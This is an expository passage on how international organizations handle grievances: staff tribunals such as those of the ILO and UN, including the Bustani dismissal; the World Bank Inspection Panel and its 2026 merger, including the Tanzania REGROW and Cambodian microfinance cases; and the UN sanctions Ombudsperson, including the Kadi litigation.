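The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, has legal immunity, so its officials cannot take employment disputes to national courts. ILO (2015) gives this as the reason for providing an independent tribunal. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, created the tribunal in 1927. The ILO took it over in 1946 and opened it to staff of other organizations in 1949. By 2015, 59 organizations used it. A tribunal also helps an organization defend its immunity, because some national judges ask whether the employee had another remedy.

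The UN has its own system for staff complaints. Panels of fellow employees used to examine them, which satisfied neither staff nor management, according to a United Nations report. Since 1 July 2009, professional judges at the UN Dispute Tribunal have heard cases first, and either side can appeal to the UN Appeals Tribunal. The World Bank Group has had a tribunal since 1980.

The main rules are in the ILO's *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization*, the United Nations (2023) text of the Dispute Tribunal's statute, and the World Bank Administrative Tribunal's *Statute*:

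| | ILO tribunal | UN Dispute Tribunal | World Bank tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Current and former officials of the ILO and participating organizations, and people who inherit their rights | Current and former UN staff, and people claiming for a dead or incapacitated employee | Current and former staff, their representatives, and pension beneficiaries |
| Time limit | 90 days from the final decision | Usually 90 days from management's reply, or from the date the reply was due | 120 days, usually from the end of internal appeals |
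| Remedy | Annulment or an order to perform an obligation; money if neither is possible or advisable | The same orders, but the UN may pay instead in cases about appointment, promotion or termination | The same orders, unless the Bank reasonably finds them impracticable or against its interest; then money |
| Cap on compensation | None | Normally two years' net base salary, more in exceptional cases | None, but only for actual damages |
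| Appeal | None | To the UN Appeals Tribunal | None |

Employees must normally ask the organization to reconsider a decision before they file a case with a tribunal. At the UN, management has 30 days to reply in headquarters cases and 45 in others. According to UN figures for 2023, management upheld 277 decisions and reversed 11, while 97 requests ended in some other way.

Filing a case does not suspend the decision, so a dismissed employee is usually out of work while the case continues. A UN judge can temporarily suspend a decision that appears unlawful, but only if the matter is urgent and the damage would be irreparable. The judge can do this while management is reconsidering the decision or during the case itself, except that decisions on appointment, promotion or termination cannot be suspended during the case. The World Bank's tribunal is fairly quick, averaging eight months from application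 to judgment according to its 2024 annual report (World Bank Administrative Tribunal).

The UN's cap on compensation has long been controversial. The Joint Inspection Unit (2004), the UN system's oversight body, recommended aligning the UN tribunal's compensation rules with those of the ILO's tribunal, which have no cap. The General Assembly replaced the UN tribunal five years later but kept a cap on compensation.

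### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, which was to end on 12 May 2005.

By early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani to resign. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has maintained that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors a year before the American invasion. In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council. The motion received 17 votes in favor and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, and failed because it needed the support of two thirds of all the Council's members. The United States then called a special session of the Conference of the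 States Parties, in which every member sits. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

On 19 July, two days before the time limit expired, Bustani filed a complaint with the ILO Administrative Tribunal, whose jurisdiction the OPCW had accepted in 1997. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* dealt at length with the OPCW's objections to its jurisdiction.

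The OPCW first argued that only "staff members" could use the tribunal and that its Director-General was not one, because its regulations placed staff under his authority and its staff rules applied to people he had appointed. The judges concluded that he was an international civil servant with the same right to a judge as his subordinates, because he received benefits under the staff regulations and the chemical weapons treaty barred him, like the rest of the staff, from taking instructions from any government. The OPCW also pointed out that UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, had included a clause in its own head's contract giving the tribunal jurisdiction. The judges did not accept that the lack of such a clause in the Director-General's contract removed his right.

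The second objection was that the dismissal was a political decision by the organization's highest body. The tribunal had once refused to review a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's governing conference. It distinguished that case because the OPCW's Conference had ended one person's appointment, which made the decision administrative "even if it is based on political considerations". This was the boldest step in the judgment, and the tribunal explained it the least. The vote was plainly political, since it took place in an assembly of governments and the United States had openly sought it. But excluding political decisions from review would have given the least protection to the officials most exposed to pressure from governments.

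The OPCW also objected that Bustani had skipped its internal Appeals Council. He would have had to appeal the member states' decision to a body set up under his own authority, then wait for a final ruling from his successor. Both sides agreed that this made no sense, so the tribunal let him bring his case to it directly.

On the merits, the judges found that the special session had been properly convened and that the Conference had broad powers over the organization. But they called the Conference's reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague", since it had cited only a lack of confidence in the Director-General. They held that letting member states end an appointment at will would leave officials open to pressure and political change, and that a fixed term helps protect the head of an organization from both. Grave misconduct might exceptionally justify removal, but only after a procedure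 in which the person could present a defense to an independent and impartial body.

Bustani had known the American accusations for weeks and had answered them, but no neutral body had decided whether they were true. The governments that voted on his removal could hardly be neutral. The judges annulled the decision for this reason, without ruling on his claim that the Conference had given in to an American threat to withhold money. The judgment protects international officials from dismissal without a fair procedure, but it does not settle how hard a government may press for an official's dismissal.

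The OPCW had to pay Bustani his salary and most allowances up to May 2005, minus any sums it had paid him when he left. It also had to pay €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to the OPCW's own aid program for developing countries. The judgment did not reinstate him. He had not asked for that, and the OPCW had found a replacement within months. About three years' pay is a modest sum for governments determined to remove an official. Under the UN's rules, the normal limit of two years' salary could have made the award smaller.

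### Reviewing a promotion

Few staff cases involve a vote of governments. Many concern a manager's choice of whom to hire, promote or keep, and the tribunals leave the organization considerable discretion over such choices. Commentary on the statute of the IMF's tribunal similarly refers to "noninterference with the proper exercise of authority". The ILO tribunal has long used a standard list of grounds for overturning such a choice: lack of authority, breach of a rule of form or procedure, an error of fact or law, failure to consider an essential fact, abuse of authority, or a clearly mistaken conclusion from the evidence.

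Suppose a health agency chooses one of two doctors to lead its malaria program, and the other contests the choice. She would have a case if the official who signed the appointment had no power to make it, or if the selection panel skipped a required written test, credited her rival with a degree he did not have, or never looked at her performance reports. If the director rejected her for her work in the staff union, that would be an abuse of authority, though this is probably the hardest ground to prove because managers rarely put such motives in writing. She would almost certainly lose if she argued only that she was the better doctor, because the judges review only how the agency made the choice.

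An employee who proves a mistake may still receive nothing. In *Bofill* (2011), a dispute over promotions at the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, the UN Appeals Tribunal held that an irregularity brings no remedy if the employee had no foreseeable chance of promotion. Awards can also be small. *Semi-Annual Review of ILO Administrative Tribunal Decisions* (Fauth, 2008) lists a selection case against the World Health Organization, Judgment 2640, in which the complainant received $5,000 in moral damages.

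Judges review disciplinary cases more closely than hiring decisions because they are used to deciding the facts on which punishment depends, but lack some of the expertise needed to choose, for example, a malaria specialist. Under a 2023 amendment, the UN Dispute Tribunal must consider whether evidence established the facts, whether they amount to misconduct, whether the employee had due process, and whether the penalty was proportionate.

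### Why organizations have to pay

A staff tribunal cannot enforce its own judgments, and the governments that lose a case may also control the budget. The UN General Assembly faced this problem after the UN's first Administrative Tribunal awarded about $180,000 to eleven American employees in 1953. The Secretary-General had dismissed them after they refused to answer a US Senate subcommittee's questions about communist activities. The United States opposed paying, and the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to pay.

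In its 1954 advisory opinion, *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to three that the UN General Assembly could not refuse to give effect to the tribunal's awards. The Court reasoned that the Assembly had created a judicial body, not an advisory committee, and that the tribunal's statute made its judgments final. A judgment therefore bound the UN as the employer, and the Assembly, as one of the UN's organs, had to honor it. The judges also thought that denying staff any judicial or arbitral remedy would be hard to reconcile with the UN Charter's aim of promoting freedom and justice for individuals.

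The opinion still allowed governments to change the rules for future cases. In 1955 the Assembly created a procedure for the Court to review the tribunal's judgments, then abolished it forty years later. The ILO tribunal had a similar procedure, but only the organization could start it. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects, used it to challenge a judgment in favor of Ana Teresa Saez García, whose contract it had not renewed. The tribunal had awarded her two years' pay and damages.

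The Court upheld that award unanimously on 1 February 2012, but it strongly criticized the procedure. An employee who lost could not ask for review, and Saez García could submit her views to the Court only through the Fund, her opponent in the case. To limit the imbalance, the Court held no oral hearing and required the Fund to pass on her statements. In 2016 the ILO removed the procedure from the tribunal's statute, which made the two sides equal because neither could now appeal. The UN's system is fairer to an employee who gets a bad first judgment, but it also lets an organization with permanent lawyers prolong a case that the employee has won.

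### Job cuts and a heavier caseload

These tribunals now face many dismissals. The UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026). In May, UNHCR had about 3,000 international staff for 1,800 positions and planned to terminate the contracts of those without a post by the end of September (*Cash-strapped UN refugee agency to cut more jobs, even as crises mount*, The Straits Times, 2026). The World Health Organization, whose staff use the ILO tribunal, was losing more than 2,000 jobs.

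The UN Dispute Tribunal had a light caseload before the crisis, with 198 new cases in 2023, down from 235 in 2022. Governments expect the caseload to grow. In late 2025 the General Assembly's legal committee discussed whether the system could handle more cases while the UN was short of cash, according to a United Nations summary. Delegates worried that too few employees could get a lawyer from the UN's staff legal aid office. One view in the debate was that reinstatement becomes harder to carry out as time passes, a problem that mass redundancies could make more common.

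Many of these employees may also have sued too early. Modulaw's *Case Law Digest 2025* describes a case in which UNHCR cut 24 positions in Bangladesh for budget reasons, and an employee challenged the loss of hers as retaliation. The Dispute Tribunal held that discontinuing a post is not in itself a decision it can review. Staff usually have to wait to sue until the organization ends or declines to renew their contract.

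In 2026 the tribunal took a similar approach to 438 employees who contested a new rule that put an expiry date on roster memberships, which had been indefinite. Rosters are lists of approved candidates from which UN managers can recruit. The tribunal dismissed the case on the grounds that its statute does not allow collective applications, that the rule was a general one, and that nobody suffers harm until they apply for a job and the UN turns them down. *What Dispute Tribunal Reveals About the UN Internal Justice System* (Abdellaoui, 2026) calls this a "procedural shield" and argues that losing a place on a roster damages a career at once. That argument is persuasive, since a roster place has value before anyone uses it. A staff tribunal also does not have to exclude general rules. The IMF's can review them directly, including employment policies that the IMF's Executive Board has adopted.

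An organization that dislikes the ILO tribunal's rulings can withdraw from the tribunal's jurisdiction. It must promise to carry out judgments in pending cases and, where appropriate, give its reasons and say what will replace the tribunal. The ILO's Governing Body then takes note of the withdrawal, but the tribunal's statute gives it no power to refuse or to insist on an equally independent replacement. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the tribunal accepts no new complaints against the organization.

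### People who are not staff

Outside applicants, such as a company that loses a tender or a scientist who is refused a grant, have no standing before these tribunals, even if the organization clearly broke its rules. The ILO tribunal can hear disputes over contracts with the ILO if the contract provides for it, but a rejected bidder has no contract.

Even some people who work for an organization fall outside the tribunal system. Governments want to let UN interns and most unpaid volunteers ask management to reconsider a decision, but not take it to the tribunals. For consultants and other non-staff personnel, the UN plans informal settlement followed by simplified arbitration, according to a draft letter on the 2025 debate (United Nations (2025)).

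If the imaginary compute body joined the ILO tribunal, the official who refused the AI firm's training run could challenge her dismissal there, but the firm could not challenge the refusal.

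## The World Bank Inspection Panel and its 2026 merger

Staff tribunals can order an organization to pay compensation, but only its employees can use them. Villagers who lose land or income because of a World Bank project can complain to the Inspection Panel. Its three members investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies and publish their findings. The Bank's Board of Executive Directors, which represents the member governments, then decides what to do.

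The Bank had lent money for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river in western India. People facing displacement formed a protest movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan, and the campaign against the dam led the Board to create the Panel in 1993. In Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer of the German environmental group Urgewald calls the Panel a political concession that the Bank's management and several member states never fully accepted.

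### From complaint to action plan

At least two people affected by a project must file the complaint together. They do not need a lawyer, and they can ask the Panel to keep their names confidential. They have to explain how the project has harmed them or is likely to, and how the harm results from the Bank's failure to apply its policies, for example on resettlement. They must also have raised the problem with the Bank's management first.

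Once the Panel registers a complaint, management answers it in writing. The Panel then checks whether the complaint is eligible and recommends for or against an investigation, which needs the Board's approval. If the Board approves an investigation, the complainants and the borrowing government can first try to settle the matter through dispute resolution. If they don't reach a settlement, the Panel investigates.

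The Panel reviews the Bank's conduct, not the borrower's. It visits the area and judges for itself whether the Bank assessed the risks properly and whether the Bank's failures contributed to the harm, but it has no mandate to recommend a remedy. Instead, the managers whose mistakes the Panel has described write an action plan to correct them. They agree with the government on its share of the work, then send the plan to the Board for approval.

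The Panel receives few complaints. They have come from 56 countries, according to *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* (2026), a Down To Earth article by the legal academics Bradlow and Hunter, who were involved in setting up the Panel. A complaint from 2023 is number 165 in the Panel's files, which suggests that the Panel had received only five or six a year. One reason may be that borrowers have no duty to tell residents about the Panel. Many residents do not know that the Bank is paying for the project, according to the *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) of a Task Force that the World Bank Group's Boards had engaged to study a merger. The Task Force also found the Panel's admission rules more complex and restrictive than those of comparable development banks.

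### The ombudsman and the mediators

The Panel deals only with the Bank's lending to governments. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), created in 1999, covers the group's private-sector arms, the International Finance Corporation (IFC) and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures investors against political risks. The CAO investigates, mediates and gives the two institutions general advice. It faulted the IFC over the Tata Mundra power plant.

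The Bank had no mediation office of its own at this level until September 2020, when the Board set up the Dispute Resolution Service and placed it alongside the Panel in a joint Accountability Mechanism, as the World Bank (2021) announced. The three offices differ in how much they can do without permission:

| | Inspection Panel | Dispute Resolution Service | CAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | World Bank projects | World Bank projects | Projects of the IFC and the guarantee agency |
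| How a case begins | Complaint from affected people | Offer to both sides after the Panel recommends an investigation and the Board approves it | Complaint, or the CAO's own initiative |
| Who approves an investigation | The Board | Does not investigate | The CAO |
| Can recommend remedies | No | No, it helps the parties agree on one | Yes |
| Follow-up | Needs the Board's approval to verify an action plan | Monitors a settlement only if the parties agree | Monitors settlements and action plans |

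The CAO's power to open a case without a complaint matters most when the people harmed are unlikely to complain. In 2020 it used this power to investigate Bridge International Academies, an IFC-backed chain of private schools in Africa, where the problems included alleged child sexual abuse.

Participants give CAO mediation fairly good ratings. In surveys covering 23 dispute resolution cases between 2017 and 2024, community members and the IFC's corporate clients both rated the process and its outcomes at about 7 to 8 out of 10, while non-governmental organizations that had filed complaints gave roughly 5 to 7. Participants were least satisfied with how long the CAO's compliance investigations took. The Task Force also said that many Panel and CAO findings had led to some form of remedy, though it described its assessment as mainly qualitative.

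### Ruaha National Park

In September 2017 the Board approved a $150 million credit for REGROW, a project to improve the management of parks in southern Tanzania and attract more tourists to them. One of the agencies in charge was Tanzania National Parks, whose rangers patrol Ruaha National Park. The project supplied some of the rangers' equipment.

Two local residents complained to the Panel on 20 June 2023, with advice from the Oakland Institute, a US civil society organization. They asked for confidentiality because they feared retaliation. According to the Inspection Panel's *Board Discusses Panel’s Investigation Report on Tanzania REGROW Project*, they alleged that five villages in the park, with about 21,000 inhabitants, had received notice of impending evictions. They also said rangers kept herders off grazing land, at times with excessive force, and seized large numbers of cattle.

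The Panel recommended an investigation that September, and the Board approved it in November. The investigation did not initially cover resettlement, which the Panel considered outside the project's scope at that stage. The parties did not agree to dispute resolution. In April 2024, the Bank suspended payments because the government had started preparing to resettle people without following the project's rules. The residents filed a second complaint about two weeks later, and the Board let the Panel add resettlement to the investigation.

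The Panel reported on 16 September 2024 that the Bank had breached its policies on involuntary resettlement, environmental assessment and project financing, and that these breaches had contributed to the harm. Tanzanian law forbids people to live in a national park or use its land without authorization. Better-equipped rangers would enforce that law more effectively, so people who lived or grazed cattle there risked losing their homes or income. The Bank had failed to recognize this when it prepared the project. Management conceded that it had underestimated the risks, and that the consequences included injuries and deaths among villagers and rangers.

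In November 2024, before the Board had dealt with the report, Tanzania cancelled the project, as its agreement with the Bank allowed. The Bank could no longer use project funds to pay for remedies or require Tanzania to follow the Bank's resettlement policy. The government still agreed to cooperate on an action plan, which the Board approved on 1 April 2025, more than 21 months after the first complaint.

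Most of what the residents received came through new projects, which the World Bank's *First Progress Report on the Implementation of Management’s Action Plan* (2026) describes. A $2.8 million grant supports 45 villages, including the five inside the park, or about $62,000 per village. The money funds boreholes, cattle troughs, and small grants for activities such as beekeeping and rice farming. A separate $100 million program for rural communities covers 65 districts across Tanzania, including areas around the park but not the villages inside it. The government expanded its complaint procedures and promised not to resettle the villages "in the foreseeable future". The Bank added a telephone hotline for complaints.

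In February 2026 management reported that it and the government had completed every action in the plan. This was true in a narrow sense, because for the new projects the plan mainly required the parties to prepare them and get them approved. By late October 2025 the Bank had paid out only 41 percent of the $2.8 million grant, and that money went to the water board running the project, not to the villagers. The promise on resettlement also looks uncertain. In September 2025 local media reported that Tanzania's president had told an election rally that the five villages would have to move. The government later repeated its assurance to the Bank, which had heard of no new preparations for resettlement. However, the Bank has no legal means of enforcing that assurance.

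The residents received no compensation for lost cattle or grazing. When they asked for it again in October 2025, management answered that their claims arose from a 2008 expansion of the park, nine years before the project, and were outside the Bank's remit. The Oakland Institute (2025) disputes this, citing a government notice of October 2023 that changed the park's boundaries. It says the expansion affected more than 84,000 people in at least 28 villages. If the claims arose from the 2023 change, they arose while the Bank was financing the park's management, and the Bank's reason for refusing compensation is much weaker.

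In its *Recommendation for Verification of the Implementation of the Management Action Plan* (2025), the Panel asked the Board to let two Panel personnel visit the area for three or four days to check the results. It said the case met all eight criteria for such a check, and cited reports of two more deaths in April and May 2025. Even if approved, the visit would have covered only the Bank's own actions under the plan, although much of what the villagers feared depended on the government.

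### The case for one office

The Boards engaged the Task Force in September 2025. They wanted the group's institutions, which increasingly finance the same projects, to work more closely together. A person with a complaint about such a project has to work out which office covers which lender. The Task Force noted that online searches on how to complain about a World Bank project lead to different places depending on the wording.

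Another argument for the merger was fairness, since people harmed by a private project could reach the CAO under simple rules, while people harmed by a public one faced the Panel's stricter rules. The Panel defended its rules by describing itself as a last resort, and warned that looser ones could flood it with cases that the Bank's ordinary grievance service now handles. The Task Force disagreed, partly because most comparable banks no longer treat investigation as a last resort. In 2024, an outside review recommended relaxing the Panel's admission rules. The Board did not relax them when it revised the Panel's governing resolution in 2025, although it could have done so without a merger.

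The Task Force considered options from harmonizing the rules of separate offices to replacing those offices with a single one. Its March 2026 draft presented three possible structures and a shared web portal for complaints. In *CAO Comments on the Draft Report of the Task Force* (2026), the CAO welcomed the portal but warned that changing the rules and the structure together could cause disruption and backlogs. It also objected to a model with two heads, which it thought could fragment services. Bradlow and Hunter preferred two separate bodies, one for investigations and one for dispute resolution, both protected from management pressure.

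On 8 June 2026 the Boards chose a single Independent Accountability Mechanism for the whole group. It will investigate, mediate and advise, and its head will report to the Boards instead of management. The World Bank (2026) promised that "non-regression" would guide the new rules, meaning that they should not weaken existing policies and mandates. It also said that the merger would not affect any active or pending case.

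The announcement left the main question open because nobody had yet written the new rules. Bradlow worried that they might not include a truly independent investigation unit. He thought the Board must appoint the unit and management must have no say in running it. Critics also complained that the Bank published the Task Force's final report only after the vote. Non-regression is hard to measure because the three offices have different powers. For example, suppose the new mechanism kept the CAO's right to start investigations but each one required Board approval, as the Panel's investigations do. People with complaints about IFC projects would then lose a good deal, even though Tanzanian herders would lose nothing.

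### The Cambodian loans

About two weeks after the merger vote, the IFC's Board overruled the CAO. The case began in 2022 with a complaint of predatory and deceptive lending, made on behalf of 18 borrowers from microfinance lenders in Cambodia. In a report that reached the Board in October 2025, the CAO found that the IFC had broken its sustainability policy when it invested in six such lenders, and that this had harmed borrowers.

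Management replied that the policy did not apply to consumer protection in microfinance. It had raised a similar objection in 2023 and then withdrawn it, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). This time the Board agreed with management. On 24 June, the IFC (2026) announced a "special" action plan for the 18 borrowers, with a local facilitator to help them seek easier repayment terms, but said there had been "no policy noncompliance". The CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, announced her resignation the next day.

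In July, the Board also told the CAO to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones while the directors discussed the policy, as the CAO reported in *IFC Board Decision on CAO Cases Relating to Financial Consumer Protection* (2026). ICIJ counted eleven suspended cases, ten in Cambodia and one in Rwanda.

The Board can reasonably argue that the body which adopts a policy may say what it covers. But directors who think a policy is unclear can clarify it for future loans. Here they settled its meaning after an investigation had found against the IFC, and their reading excluded other borrowers with similar complaints. The suspension came from a dispute over policy, not from the merger, so it did not strictly break the promise about pending cases, but it is still poor evidence for non-regression. The 18 borrowers may benefit reasonably well from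 the special plan, although they waited four years for it.

Other decisions have narrowed access. In TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), Stephanie Amoako and Megan Pearson criticize agreements under which people affected by certain jointly financed projects can use only one lender's complaint office. They also object that the Board approved a hydropower project in Bhutan, financed by both the public and private arms, without letting residents complain to the CAO.

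The Panel's chair, Ibrahim Pam, has also served as acting head of the CAO since August. On 4 November the Boards appointed Um Woo-chong as the first head of the merged mechanism, effective 18 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-ADB official Um Woo-chong named World Bank Group vice president* (2026). Um worked at the Asian Development Bank for about three decades and rose to managing director general. He knows how such banks work, but has spent much of his career working for the kind of institution that complaint offices investigate. He will serve a single five-year term and cannot work for the World Bank Group afterwards, according to the CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026). These terms offer some protection, because he does not need to please the directors to be reappointed.

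### Whom the model serves

Two residents who were afraid to be named publicly got the World Bank to admit serious mistakes, through a procedure that does not require a lawyer. The villagers near Tata Mundra had not achieved as much in court, where immunity blocked their lawsuit. The Tanzanian case also led the Bank to issue new guidance on projects in protected areas and begin training staff on it. However, an American organization advised the two residents, and people without such help often struggle to file a complaint.

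The Board's power over the outcome is the larger weakness. The UN General Assembly had to honor its staff tribunal's awards because it had created a court. The Panel and the CAO are not courts, so the directors may reject their findings or approve a plan that leaves out what the complainants asked for. Amoako and Pearson argue that without independent complaint offices, development banks would have no legitimate claim to immunity. If they are right, the Cambodian decision damages the banks' case for immunity as well as the borrowers' case. A judge deciding whether claimants had a reasonable alternative to a lawsuit would have good reason to doubt that a procedure counts as one when the defendant's board can set aside the result.

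A complaint must concern harm from a project that the World Bank Group supports, and the merged mechanism will have the same limit. A government whose loan application the Bank rejects, or a company that the IFC declines to finance, therefore cannot complain about that decision. If the imaginary compute body copied this mechanism, farmers who lost their water to one of its data centers could complain, but the state, the firm and the university group that it turned away could not.

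## Review of UN sanctions listings

The UN Security Council can have a person's bank accounts frozen in every member state without a judge's approval. A committee of all 15 Council members keeps a list of people and groups it associates with Al-Qaida or Islamic State. For the list's first ten years, no independent person or body could review a listing. Since then, people on the list have been able to petition an Ombudsperson, whose advice to remove a name now carries far more weight than a finding by the World Bank's Inspection Panel.

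### How a name gets on the list

A government proposes a name and sends the sanctions committee its reasons. If no committee member objects within ten working days, the name goes on the list. Every UN member state must then freeze the person's assets, bar them from its territory and prevent anyone from supplying them with arms. The freeze also covers money that others owe the person, such as a salary. Paying for food, rent or a lawyer requires an exemption.

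On 30 March 2026 the committee listed a Ugandan woman as a go-between in financing Islamic State in central Africa, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2026). In July it changed her year of birth from 1996 to 1989 and added an identity number. Banks screen customers against such details, so a mistake can block the account of someone else with a similar name. According to a United Nations page, people who think this has happened to them can write to a UN office called the focal point.

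The UN must notify a listed person's country within three working days of publishing the name and must publish a summary of the reasons for the listing, according to the Charity & Security Network. It does not warn the person beforehand, because they could move their money. That risk justifies postponing a hearing, but not refusing one altogether.

In 2001 the committee offered no hearing at any stage and published no reasons. Only a government could ask it to remove a name, so a listed person whose government was unwilling to help had no other way to seek removal.

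### Yassin Kadi's two lawsuits

The UN added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, to its sanctions list on 17 October 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks. Two days later the EU copied his name into a regulation, which froze his assets in all its member states.

Kadi denied supporting terrorism. He could not sue the UN, which is immune, so he sued the EU institutions responsible for the regulation and asked the EU courts in Luxembourg to annul it as it applied to him. He argued that nobody had given him a hearing or shown him any evidence, and that the freeze violated his right to property.

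In September 2005, Yassin Kadi lost his challenge to the EU regulation that implemented the UN sanctions list. The lower EU court, then called the Court of First Instance, reasoned that UN members must put their Charter obligations ahead of other treaties and that the EU had no discretion over which names to copy from the list. Reviewing the regulation would therefore have meant indirectly reviewing the Security Council's decision. The judges were willing to test that decision only against *jus cogens* rules, such as the ban on torture, and found no breach.

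The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, overturned this ruling on 3 September 2008. It held that all EU acts must respect fundamental rights, including those that carry out Security Council resolutions, and that EU courts must in principle review such acts in full. It accepted that the EU could not have warned Kadi before the first freeze. But in the years that followed, the EU never told him the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and the judges could not check whether the freeze was justified. The Court annulled the regulation as it applied to him.

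The Court said that it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the UN's decision. This allowed it to hear the case, because the EU, unlike the Security Council, could be sued in EU courts. It also meant that Kadi stayed on the UN list, and countries outside the EU still had to freeze his assets. EU governments faced a conflict because the UN Charter required them to freeze his money, but the EU's highest court had ruled that they could not do it in this way.

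The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. In October 2008 the European Commission, the EU's executive, obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee and sent it to Kadi. He replied in November, and the Commission listed him again before the end of that month.

Kadi sued a second time and won in September 2010. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed, and the freeze continued because, under the EU courts' rules, the annulment of a regulation takes effect only once any appeal has failed. Kadi also petitioned the Ombudsperson, and on 5 October 2012 the UN committee removed his name from its list. The EU did the same within days. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 18 July 2013, nine months after he had come off both lists.

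Kadi won twice in court, but his money was released through the UN's Ombudsperson procedure. His first victory, in 2008, threatened to open a gap in UN sanctions across the whole EU, and many lawyers see it as a main reason why the Security Council created the Ombudsperson fifteen months later.

The European Court of Human Rights has also held a state responsible for the way it carried out a listing. Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman on the Al-Qaida list, lived in an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometers in Switzerland. The Swiss authorities would not let him cross their territory, which confined him to the enclave for years. In 2012 the court held that Switzerland had some latitude in applying the travel ban and should have used it to accommodate his unusual situation.

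Review by national and regional courts can make sanctions uneven, because a person's assets may be frozen in one country but not in another. Governments can largely avoid this by giving their courts the reasons and evidence for a listing. A more serious weakness is that a listed person whose assets are all in a country where judges are reluctant to challenge listings gains little from a favourable precedent set by the EU courts in Luxembourg.

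### From petition to recommendation

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009. Only people and groups on the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list can use it. They can petition in any format and do not need a lawyer, according to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*.

The Ombudsperson starts by asking governments for information, especially the one that proposed the listing and that of the petitioner's home country. This stage took six months in most recent cases. A dialogue with the petitioner follows, which takes two to four months and usually includes an in-person interview. In one recent case the Ombudsperson could not contact the petitioner directly for security reasons and spoke to a relative and a lawyer instead. The Ombudsperson then writes a report recommending that the name be kept or removed, and presents it to the committee.

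The Ombudsperson assesses whether the information available now gives a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing, a standard much easier for governments to meet than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The Ombudsperson judges the facts afresh and is not bound by a national court's findings. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, explained in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) that the review does not extend to the original decision. People can therefore get off the list whether they left Al-Qaida years ago or never belonged to it, but those who never belonged get no ruling that the committee was wrong to list them.

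At first the Ombudsperson's recommendations were only advisory, and a single committee member could keep a name on the list. The Security Council changed the rule in June 2011, and a name now stays on the list if the Ombudsperson recommends keeping it. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them or one member refers the case to the full Council. As with WTO panel reports, one government cannot block the result in the committee by itself. The referral is a loophole because the five permanent members have a veto in the Council, but no government is known to have defeated a recommendation this way.

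The committee received Lionel Dumont's petition on 28 December 2023. The Ombudsperson finished gathering information in June 2024, submitted the report in October and presented it on 23 December. The sanctions ended 60 days later, on 21 February 2025. The five most recent cases with a known outcome took between twelve and a half and fourteen months from the committee's receipt of the petition to the decision. That is faster than Kadi's lawsuits, but the petitioner's assets stay frozen while the petition is pending.

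By 28 March 2025, the Ombudsperson's office had accepted 112 petitions, according to *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum, 2025). Of the 105 petitions that had completed the procedure, 33 had failed and 72 had succeeded, which led to the removal of 67 people and 28 entities from the list. The committee removed another name on 9 June 2025 after an Ombudsperson's report, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

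The success rate is nearly 70 percent, and success matters more here than it did at the UN's human rights panel in Kosovo, because a favorable recommendation normally ends the sanctions. The rate may reflect who applies. Petitions have averaged only about seven a year, and Malanjum thought that many listed people, and even their governments, did not know about the office. He raised the problem with governments in Southeast Asia in particular.

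### Evidence that governments keep secret

Listings are often based on intelligence. A government that reveals it may expose an informant or a tapped telephone, but a petitioner who does not know the evidence cannot answer it.

The Ombudsperson has 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, plus one for a particular case. These agreements and arrangements let a government settle in advance what the Ombudsperson may see and how much of it may appear in the report. The Ombudsperson must respect the government's conditions. Cooperation still varies considerably. In the two cases that ended between late March and late September 2024, seven states did not reply. Some of the governments that had proposed listings sent detailed information, while others only stated a position.

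At the time of a listing, the committee has heard only from governments. Malanjum therefore concluded that once the petitioner has given an explanation, governments that want to keep the listing must answer it with more than the published summary, or at least explain why the summary still holds. A government that stays silent risks losing the case.

Petitioners learn part of the case against them from that summary and from the Ombudsperson's questions. Since June 2024 they have also received the Ombudsperson's report, with passages removed for security reasons, whether or not they succeed; before that, they received only a summary of it. This is an improvement, but the report arrives after the committee has decided. Dumont received his copy almost four weeks after he came off the list. An unsuccessful petitioner can use the report to prepare a second petition, which must contain new information.

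The committee's members and the governments concerned also receive the Ombudsperson's report, but the public does not. A lawyer preparing a petition therefore cannot find out how the Ombudsperson weighed similar evidence in an earlier case, and outsiders cannot tell whether the office treats similar cases alike. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports on people who had been removed from the list, though he recognized that governments might then share less information.

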